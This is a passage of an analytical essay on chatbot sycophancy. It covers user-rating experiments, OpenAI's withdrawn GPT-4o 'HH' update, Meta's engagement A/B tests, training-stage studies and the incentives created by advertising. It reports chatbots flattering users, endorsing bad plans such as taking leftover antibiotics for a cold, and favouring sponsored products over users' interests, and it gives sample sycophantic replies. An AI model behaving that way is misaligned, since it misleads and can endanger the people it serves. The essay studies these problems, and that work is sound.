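This finding needs some caution. Lee reports the direction of the results without their size, and "similar" can cover a real difference that the experiment was too small to detect. If Hall and Hart divided their participants evenly, each group had 146 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would often miss a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

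Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in ratings between the default persona and either sycophantic one. The hard-sycophantic persona scored 0.03 points above the default on respect and 0.12 points below it on satisfaction. The personas did behave differently, with validation rising from 78% to 94% in the separate tests. With about 50 people per persona, the uncertainty on comparisons like these is roughly 0.3 points either way, so sycophancy could still modestly raise or lower ratings.

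A much larger experiment narrows the range. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and collected ratings of about 10,000 conversations. They compared a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT's default with a more sycophantic version, whose system prompt differed only by an added instruction to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide".

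After each conversation, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it was, each from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew the chatbots might differ in style, but not that the difference was sycophancy. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these answers determined which chatbot they got later, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly.

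| | Average, both versions | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The extra sycophancy slightly lowered all three measures. The evidence for a fall is strongest for usefulness (p < 0.01), weaker for enjoyment (p < 0.05), and weakest for the wish to reuse the chatbot (p < 0.10), where the plausible range runs from a drop of about three percentage points to no change. That range almost rules out the increase a company would need to attract the average user by making its chatbot agree more.

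Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. The choice of model mattered more to participants than the level of sycophancy, and they preferred GPT-5.2, the newer model, on every measure. Many GPT-4o admirers had protested when OpenAI replaced it, so reactions to a few minutes with an unnamed chatbot may be poor evidence of the attachments people form over months.

### How the default chatbot changed decisions

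Conlon and Schwardmann mainly wanted to know whether sycophantic advice pushes people further towards what they were already inclined to do. They took 30 decision problems from earlier economics research and gave each participant ten. Some problems, such as working out a tax bill, had correct answers. Others depended on taste or values, such as deciding how much to pay for coffee or how much money to share with a stranger. Most of the 30 involved real money.

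In the sharing task, for example, a participant had $3 and could send any part of it to another person. The amount sent would double, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost.

1. The participant read the problem and answered two questions to check that they had understood it.
2. They said which way they were leaning, here towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
3. At random, they got no chatbot, the default chatbot or the more sycophantic one. Those with a chatbot opened with a ready-made message stating the problem and their leaning, which they could edit, and talked for up to four minutes.
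4. They made their final decision and said how sure they were that it was right for them.

Because some people got no chatbot, the researchers could tell whether either kind of AI advice was better or worse than none, as well as how the two kinds compared.

The default chatbot's replies were sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed considerations for and against each option and used another AI model to mark which ones came up in each conversation. Of the considerations the default chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's first leaning. It also tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks. In the more sycophantic version, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and both agreement and flattery increased in every task. Human raters scored a sample of the conversations, and their scores closely tracked the AI model's.

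To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers used a simple model. They labelled one direction in each task "up" and the other "down", and estimated

choice = α + β₀ · (leaned up) + β₁ · (chatbot and leaned up) + β₂ · (chatbot and leaned down) + error

Here β₀ is the gap, without a chatbot, between the final choices of people who first leaned up and those who first leaned down. β₁ and β₂ are the chatbot's effects on the first and second groups, respectively. If the chatbot hardens people's inclinations, β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, so the groups move apart and β₁ − β₂ is positive. If it draws people away from their initial inclinations, β₁ − β₂ is negative.

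Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The default chatbot moved people who leaned up down by 0.113 and people who leaned down up by 0.103:

β₁ − β₂ = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

It therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. In the sharing task, this would mean that people inclined to be generous sent a little less and people inclined to keep the money sent a little more. The estimates were in this direction in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only 10 of those were at least marginally significant individually. The only marginally significant result in the opposite direction came from the coffee-buying task.

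Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% incorrectly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups apart.

This is likely because a chatbot can mostly support the user's inclination and still tell them something new. If 62% of the considerations it raises support that inclination, the other 38% do not, and the user is less likely to have thought of those. In one task, participants decided how many tedious counting jobs to take on for pay. The default chatbot told a participant who was leaning towards more jobs that this could raise their earnings, but also that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect.

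Two other results fit this explanation and suggest that what the chatbot told people mattered more than how nicely it treated them. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the default chatbot made smaller errors than those who had not, by 0.12 standard deviations. Across tasks, the share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

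Sycophancy still affected the participants, though. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between the two groups was about 1.00 standard deviation, almost the same as without a chatbot, so its extra agreement roughly cancelled the default chatbot's moderating effect. It also made people more confident in their decisions than the default did and seemed to reduce their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

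The sycophantic version gave people more confidence but less new information, which helps explain why they rated it lower. Their ratings for usefulness fell about twice as far as their ratings for enjoyment, so they may have marked it down because it was less helpful, not because they minded the flattery.

### Why the results differ

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already validate users about as much as they want. If so, users like a chatbot more as it moves from challenging them to agreeing with them, but this liking levels off or falls somewhere near today's defaults. Taken together, the four experiments fit this pattern well.

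| Experiment | Increase in agreement | Subject | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging to agreeing | Personal situations | Agreeing, for 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective to default | Policy proposals | Default |
| Hall and Hart, as Lee reports | Challenging to default | Relationship problems | Default |
| Hall and Hart, as Lee reports | Default to validating | Relationship problems | Neither clearly |
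| Naveed and Fain | Default to hard-sycophantic | Policy proposals | Neither clearly |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default to more sycophantic | 30 mostly economic decisions | Default, by a small margin |

People preferred the more agreeable chatbot in every comparison where the alternative was less agreeable than the default, but never when the alternative was the default itself. The study by Cheng, Jurafsky and their co-authors made the first kind of comparison. Stanford (2026) reports that its participants still preferred the agreeable AI, but the researchers had instructed the alternative chatbot to resist sycophancy.

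A rival explanation is that the topic matters more than the starting point. People who describe a painful situation may want understanding, while people deciding how to invest may want facts. That would explain why Ibrahim and colleagues, who asked about personal situations, found a preference for sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann, who asked mostly about money, found none.

The simplest version of this explanation fails to account for two results. Naveed and Fain's participants preferred the default to the more candid persona even though they were discussing plastic bans and working hours, not their private lives. Hall and Hart's participants were discussing relationships, where a taste for extra validation should have been strongest, but they liked the default about as much as the chatbot built to validate them.

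It is harder to rule out a weaker claim, that liking levels off in both settings but at a higher level of agreement for personal matters. In a task with money at stake, a chatbot that leaves out half of the argument can cost the user money. In a conversation about a friendship, the user may have no way to tell what the chatbot left out, and may count feeling understood as a large part of the help. Conlon and Schwardmann concede that sycophancy could affect choices more strongly where people's identity or self-image is involved, which their tasks mostly avoided. Their participants were also less likely to want a chatbot's help with moral decisions than with other kinds, so the tasks may not resemble the conversations in which people seek approval.

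Hall and Hart's result can't rule this version out. A default chatbot may already be so validating about relationships that an instruction to validate adds very little. The two chatbots would then earn similar ratings because they gave similar answers, and the result wouldn't show how people react to a real increase in validation.

"Default" is a loose label for a point on a scale. Naveed and Fain used a small model without persona instructions as their default, while Conlon and Schwardmann used one of two larger models, prompted to have a friendly conversation and keep replies short. Neither exactly matches what a ChatGPT user gets, and any default may agree more on some subjects than on others.

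The experiments also measured liking in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to choose after trying all three styles on the same problem, which makes small differences easy to notice. Participants in Hall and Hart's experiment and in Naveed and Fain's each used only one chatbot and rated it without a direct comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used several, but for a different decision each time. A preference that is obvious when people compare styles side by side could disappear when they rate them separately. That might explain some of the levelling off in the two smaller experiments, but it does not easily explain why the extra sycophancy lowered ratings in the largest one.

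The levelling-off hypothesis explains more of the evidence, and the topic probably affects where preference levels off. A single experiment could test both ideas. It would compare chatbots at four levels of sycophancy, from challenging to more sycophantic than the default, on both personal and economic problems, and ask participants the same questions about how much they liked the chatbot. If people discussing personal problems clearly preferred the most sycophantic chatbot, that would count against the levelling-off hypothesis.

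### Why an average cannot predict a menu

Even if the hypothesis is right and the average user wants no more agreement than the default provides, a menu might still not be safe from flattery, because each user picks from it separately.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 users like a more flattering persona 0.3 points less than the default, and the other 40 like it 0.4 points more. The average rating falls by 0.02 points, so a company that had to choose one persona for everybody would have a slight reason to keep the default. But if the company let users choose between the two, 40 of them would have a reason to switch. The small average declines that Conlon and Schwardmann found could come from a split like this or from a mild dislike that nearly everyone shared.

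Some evidence suggests that people differ in whether they prefer flattering answers. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 45.4% of participants chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot, and the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied were also divided. If preferences differ this much, a menu of personas might reduce sycophancy for some users and increase it for others, with little change in the average.

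None of the four experiments measured how people choose from such a menu. Most participants could not choose among the chatbots, and none saw a description of what they were getting. With descriptions on a real menu, some people might avoid a persona that openly promised to agree with them, while others might pick "Friendly" for its warmth and get more agreement than they expected.

The conversations in the experiments by Naveed and Fain and by Conlon and Schwardmann were also short, typically three or four exchanges, or about three minutes. A preset can stay on for months, long enough for a user to grow attached to it or tired of it. The evidence on which is more common is thin and mixed. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating an agreeing chatbot as more understanding than a neutral one, but the heavy users TechRadar interviewed came to doubt the praise.

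According to LaMontagne, researchers in the experiment now under way at MIT assign participants at random and vary how sycophantic the chatbot's answers are. They also ask participants how confident they are at the start and how much they recognise the sycophancy. This design can show how different levels of sycophancy affect people, but not which level they would choose.

Finding out whether users prefer flattering personas would require records from a real product showing how many users ever change the default, which presets they choose, how long they keep them and what they switch to next. The one figure of this kind that OpenAI gave for Nerdy, 2.5% of all responses, is far from enough because it measures the share of responses rather than users, and because the preset was chosen for playfulness more than praise.

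## Whether competition for users selects for flattery

In the experiments, the average user did not want more agreement than a default chatbot already gives. A company could still end up supplying more, because it acts on what people click, whether they come back and which persona they keep. A flattering version may do slightly better on these measures, and the company repeats the comparison with every update.

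### Four routes to a more flattering chatbot

Training on feedback signals changes the model itself.

1. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers, or choose the better of two answers that the chatbot shows side by side.
2. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these reactions from the text of a conversation.
3. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's predictions to score the chatbot's answers.
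4. If users approve of flattering answers slightly more often than candid ones, the reward model scores flattery higher. The chatbot then learns to flatter everyone, including people who would have clicked thumbs-down.

The user who rates a chatbot's answer is usually the one who asked the question. The AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and grades the answer. The economist Canice Prendergast described a similar problem inside firms in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager who can't check a subordinate's findings will judge them partly by whether they match the manager's own impression, so the subordinate gains by reporting what the manager probably already thinks. The café's would-be owner is in the manager's position, because nobody knows yet whether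 the café will fail, and the owner can only grade the chatbot's answer against the hope that it won't.

In A/B testing, a company compares several finished models that differ in many small ways and releases the one with the best figures. If one candidate happens to flatter more and people return to it slightly more often, the company may release it without knowing that flattery was the reason. That model then becomes the baseline that the next candidate has to beat.

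Flattery can also spread without any change to the chatbots, if people leave candid personas or providers sooner than flattering ones. Competition between companies does not necessarily prevent this. *The Market for News* (2005), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, models newspapers whose readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. When all readers share the same beliefs, two competing papers slant the news as much as a monopolist would but charge less. When readers disagree, the two papers slant in opposite directions, and a reader can get a balanced picture by reading both. But a single chatbot can slant its answers towards each user separately, so a user who asks a second chatbot may get agreement again instead of an opposing view.

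The last route is for a company to count which presets people choose from the personality menu, take the popular ones as evidence of what users want, and make the next default more like them. But the people who open the menu may not be typical. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users never open it and that 60 of the other 100 choose a flattering preset. That is 60% of those who chose but only 6% of all users. If the company relied on the 60% figure, it would give a more flattering default to 900 people who had never asked for one.

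### How a short test can pick the wrong persona

In an invented example, a flattering and a candid persona start with 100,000 users each. Every week, 84% of the flattering persona's users return for another week, compared with 80% of the candid persona's. Nobody new arrives and nobody switches. After *n* weeks, the flattering persona's share of the remaining users is

share = 0.84ⁿ / (0.84ⁿ + 0.80ⁿ)

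The four-percentage-point gap is barely noticeable after a week, but it compounds. After 26 weeks, the flattering persona has 78% of the remaining users.

Now suppose that people tire of the praise, as the heavy users TechRadar interviewed did, and the flattering persona's weekly return rate falls to 78% after week 8.

| | Flattering persona | Candid persona | Flattering share |
|---|---|---|---|
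| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Week 1 | 84,000 | 80,000 | 51% |
| Week 8 | 24,788 | 16,777 | 60% |
| Week 26, if return stays at 84% | 1,075 | 302 | 78% |
| Week 26, if return falls to 78% after week 8 | 283 | 302 | 48% |

In the second case the flattering persona leads until week 23. A company that stopped the test at week 8 would see it ahead with 60% and release it, although the candid persona ends up with more users. If people never tire of the praise, though, a longer test only strengthens the case for the flattering persona.

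The example exaggerates how much the mix of users would shift in a real product, because new people keep arriving. If equal numbers joined each persona every week and the return rates stayed at 84% and 80%, the flattering persona's share would settle at about 56%. It would be higher only if newcomers also preferred that persona, or if the company made it the default.

### Version HH of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update is the best-documented case of a company choosing a sycophantic model based on an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the decision from their interviews, and OpenAI gave its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

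OpenAI began measuring usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research and asked why it mattered "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

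For the April update, engineers created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training. They picked the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The team had only its impressions to set against the good figures, and OpenAI released HH.

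The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

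That version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was also better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. GG had apparently done well with the public too. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that it had just reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two anonymous answers people prefer. The backlash led to the removal of a flagrantly flattering model, but GG, whose flattery was easier to miss, stayed in use.

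OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

So feedback training probably helped produce the flattery, and the A/B test then failed to catch it. This is not very surprising, because both relied on the same kind of evidence. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, they will probably also like a flattering model in a short test.

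Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, reports that many well-respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change on purpose and reversed it only because of the reaction. Lambert calls it a training and evaluation error, and says that for the leading people who train chatbots' behaviour, keeping users "isn't remotely on their radar". That may well be true of the trainers Lambert spoke to, but Turley's product team tracked how often users returned, and good results with users were part of the reason for the release.

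OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to give more weight to its testers' judgement. If the company keeps these promises, good usage figures alone will no longer be enough for it to release a flattering model.

### Engagement tests at Meta

HH was a single release. Meta has published a longer record of testing for engagement with the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. Meta's stated goal was to increase engagement, which it measured in two ways. "Breadth" is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. "Depth" is the average amount of activity among people who were active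 at all.

Meta compared each new version with the current one for seven days, typically giving each to 10% of users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth for one version and 19.4% in engagement depth for another.

Over the same period, the share of the models' responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. This is what one would expect if pleasant answers keep people talking, but it does not show that the characters became more sycophantic, since a cheerful answer can be honest and a less preachy one can be just as candid. Staff also corrected particular faults between versions, so A/B tests were only one cause of the changes.

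Version 12, the one clear failure, shows that optimizing for approval can also backfire. On real users' conversations, Meta's reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the live A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had fitted the new model to the reward model more than to users' preferences, and one visible symptom was a surge in emoji. Meta now aims to keep that win rate below 65%. Its A/B test caught a mistake in training, unlike OpenAI's test of HH.

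Nie and colleagues also found raw data on users' behaviour too noisy to rely on. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging the answers were. This avoids the problem of users grading answers to their own questions, but the annotators were still not grading for candour.

A seven-day test could not have distinguished the two cases in the invented example, because the flattering persona's return rate is 84% in both until week 8. OpenAI admitted to this kind of mistake in its first statement about GPT-4o, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

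### How much users' feedback explains

The idea that feedback makes models sycophantic is older than HH. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues showed that sycophancy was widespread in the chatbots then available. According to the summary in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), they also found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how such preferences could make chatbots more sycophantic. A reward model trained on them can learn that agreement is good, and training a chatbot against that reward model then amplifies agreement, even with false premises.

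Yang and colleagues tested how much of the problem this explains. They used three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. Pre-training first teaches a model to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour answers that evaluators chose over others. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. One, ELEPHANT, measures how far a model protects a user's self-image when giving advice, for example by validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

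| ELEPHANT score | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase came from the example answers. Across the three tests and three families, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

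This is good evidence that a chatbot can become sycophantic without any competition for users. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because these models learned from published datasets, whereas GPT-4o learned partly from its own users' clicks. Example answers can also pass on preferences indirectly. OpenAI says that humans or existing models write the answers it uses at this stage, so a newer model could learn an older one's habit of agreeing, whatever the origin of that habit. Other results also point the opposite way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, amplified sycophancy.

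*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner, Berber Jin and Keach Hagey, described how GPT-4o was trained. According to passages quoted in ziyunli's notes of the same title, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and OpenAI trained the model on their choices, which staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

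The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* reports another explanation, from the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin. Parakhin wrote that when ChatGPT's memory was new, OpenAI planned to let people see and edit the profile it had made of them. According to him, people reacted so badly to notes such as "has narcissistic tendencies" that OpenAI kept the profiles hidden and then trained the model for "extreme sycophancy". He added that keeping a separate, more direct model would have been too expensive. If this is right, the flattery was a deliberate response to users' anger. However, OpenAI did not mention this in its post-mortem, and Parakhin was describing another company's product.

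### After GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o at once. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that, after protests, Altman said within days that paying users could keep it and that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

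In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI released the enlarged personality menu the following month.

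This is the clearest sign of competitive pressure on a chatbot's manner, but it isn't evidence of pressure for flattery in particular. "Not connecting" could mean that GPT-5 was too cold, which a company can fix with warmth alone. But a team that met a goal for daily users by adding flattery would have succeeded by that measure just as well as one that added warmth.

In December, Altman raised the alarm to "code red". Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten ChatGPT on several tests, according to Search Engine Journal, and Altman wanted better personalisation, speed and reliability. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that his memo called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. This method had significantly increased daily use, and Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with its worst effects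 and could now benefit from it. Seven months after the post-mortem, the company was returning to the kind of data that had helped to produce HH, though now with tests for sycophancy that it had lacked in April.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions, so the number could be several times higher. The percentage is also a poor measure of GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since those on the free plan could not. Some of its admirers were using the model's output to build copies.

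The retirement shows that OpenAI does not always keep what its most devoted users want, but it did keep part of what they had liked. The company says it took account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it offered the Friendly preset and the warmth control as substitutes. Feedback from a small group thus influenced models that hundreds of millions of people use.

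It is unknown whether users' choices from the menu have influenced the default in the same way. The default became more conversational in January 2026. In May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the new default, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the model draws on more of what ChatGPT knows about a user. But OpenAI has not said that it based either change on which presets people picked. The May update also cut unnecessary follow-up questions in casual advice, which suggests that longer conversations were not OpenAI's only goal.

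### Subscriptions, advertising and business customers

How strongly a company is tempted to flatter users depends partly on what it charges for. When a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee talks for longer, the company earns no more and the service costs it more to run. Lambert points out that time spent on ChatGPT in this sense conflicts with OpenAI's business model, although the company must still protect its biggest advantage, ChatGPT's very wide use.

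A company that sells subscriptions depends on renewals, so it has a reason to care how people feel after months of use and to avoid flattery that they tire of. But this doesn't discourage flattery that they become attached to. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users only, attachment to a sycophantic model became a reason to subscribe. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that losing subscribers is a concern for the company. The Information's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* reports that ChatGPT also missed its target of reaching a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was only approaching that number seven months later.

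Advertising gives a company more reason to want long and frequent conversations, because each one is a chance to show an ad. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI delayed its advertising plans during the code red to concentrate on ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT now carries ads on its free and low-cost plans, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. In April 2026 OpenAI began selling ads by the click. *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (Battelle, 2026) argues that advertisers can now compare ChatGPT directly with Google or Meta, and that OpenAI will have to change its products if its ads do worse.

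ChatGPT ads do seem to be doing worse than Google search ads. According to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026), a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google, but one known advertiser paid $1.72. If Battelle is right, this puts pressure on OpenAI, but more flattery might not relieve it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that infers what a user wants over several messages and then runs an auction. An advertiser would probably pay more to appear in a short conversation about running shoes than in an hour of reassurance about a friendship.

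The more direct risk from advertising is that a chatbot serves the advertiser instead of the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's, and most models often put the company first. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. These were experiments, so they don't show how ads in ChatGPT work. Putting the company first also differs from sycophancy, since a user looking for a cheap product gains nothing from hearing about an expensive one. But a chatbot could do both by praising a user's taste to sell something.

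Business customers probably weaken the pressure to flatter. A company that pays for a coding assistant finds out fairly soon whether the code works, and flattery doesn't make up for code that fails. These customers also appear to choose largely on capability and price. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance* reports that Chinese models have taken roughly half of US businesses' AI use, measured by text processed, because they are nearly as powerful and far cheaper. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground with programmers and businesses.

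This pressure has limits. An executive who asks a chatbot to assess a strategy is in the same position as the manager in Prendergast's model, and may not learn for years whether the advice was good. A company can also sell a blunt persona to businesses and an agreeable one to everyone else. Consumers benefit from business customers' demands mainly when the company responds by making the underlying model less sycophantic, because every persona runs on that model.

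### Backlash and the survey of 54 models

Flattery can also harm a company. HH embarrassed OpenAI within a weekend, and by November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study believed that companies used flattery deliberately to keep people engaged, and some who felt manipulated began using the chatbot only for practical tasks. A company could easily miss this reaction, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day only to fix spreadsheets still counts as a daily user.

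If competition were making chatbots steadily more flattering, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend among 54 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. They sent each model the 60 opening messages from their experiment, two for each of the 30 decisions, one for each way a person might lean. All models received the same system prompt. They scored each model's first replies as they had scored the experiment's conversations.

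All 54 models were sycophantic. Each gave more supporting than opposing considerations and tended to agree with and flatter the user. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting considerations has risen only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the rise is real, models would need about ten years at that pace to reach the level of the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. Agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either.

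Conlon and Schwardmann see this as reassuring, and it is evidence against a rapid race towards flattery. It less clearly shows that competition selects only weakly for flattery. If users' liking for agreement levels off near today's defaults, companies that follow user preferences would raise sycophancy to about that point and then stop. A survey that starts near the end of this process would find little change. It would also find little change if competition pushed sycophancy up while new tests and training pushed it down.

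The companies in the survey make their money in different ways, and some give their models away, yet all of their models are sycophantic. That fits Yang and colleagues' finding that much of the problem comes from ordinary training data, before anyone measures engagement. It also means that competition has not removed sycophancy, whatever first caused it. No company in the survey had found it worthwhile to sell a model that gave users as many reasons against their leaning as for it.

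The method could also have missed some effects of competition. The researchers queried the models directly and used one system prompt for all of them, so their trend excludes the presets, memories and default instructions that companies use to adapt a chatbot to its users. They studied only first replies, so they couldn't tell whether a model gives way later in a conversation. In about a quarter of cases, the raters found no considerations on either side and the researchers counted the reply as balanced, which may make models look more alike than they are. The survey also counted each model once, regardless of how many people use it, so it would not detect users moving from candid chatbots to flattering ones. Sending the same 60 messages through every preset on ChatGPT's menu, and weighting the results by how many people use each, would come much closer to measuring the flattery that users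 receive.

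## Whether warmth can be offered without agreement

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both assume that a company can make a chatbot friendlier without making it less honest. This is clearly possible in a single reply, because a person can write one that is both friendly and honest. It is harder to get a model to do this reliably over millions of conversations when its preset is mostly just an instruction to be friendly.

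### A warm reply that disagrees completely

Suppose a user writes that their sister starts chemotherapy on Monday, and that they are worn out with worry and have caught a cold. They think some antibiotics left over from last year will clear it up before they visit her on Saturday. Antibiotics do not cure colds, and the visit could put the sister at risk.

| What the user wrote about | Warm and candid | Warm and sycophantic |
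|---|---|---|
| Worry | "I'm so sorry about your sister. No wonder you're worn out." | "I'm so sorry about your sister. You always know how to look after everyone." |
| The antibiotics | "Antibiotics won't clear up this cold, though. They work on bacteria, and viruses cause colds." | "Good thinking. Those antibiotics could be just what you need." |
| The visit | "An infection could be dangerous for her during chemotherapy. If you still have symptoms on Saturday, please call her instead." | "She'll be so happy to see you on Saturday." |
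| Wanting to be there | "I know how much you want to be with her. Shall we write something for her to open on Monday?" | "Being there is what matters most." |

The candid reply would give the same correction and advice without its sympathetic sentences, which address the user's feelings rather than their belief and plan. Softening the correction is the usual way to spoil such a reply. "Antibiotics might not be the best option here" sounds just as kind, but a tired reader could take it as permission to take them.

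Responding to feelings can be sycophantic too. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish between sycophancy about information, a user's judgements and a user's emotions. "No wonder you're worn out" is fair, given what the user has described. But if a user were furious with a friend over one unanswered message, "You have every right to be furious" would acknowledge the feeling and also endorse a judgement about the friend.

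### Training models to be warmer

The main evidence that warmth has a cost comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. (It is a separate study from the five experiments on agreeing chatbots described earlier.)

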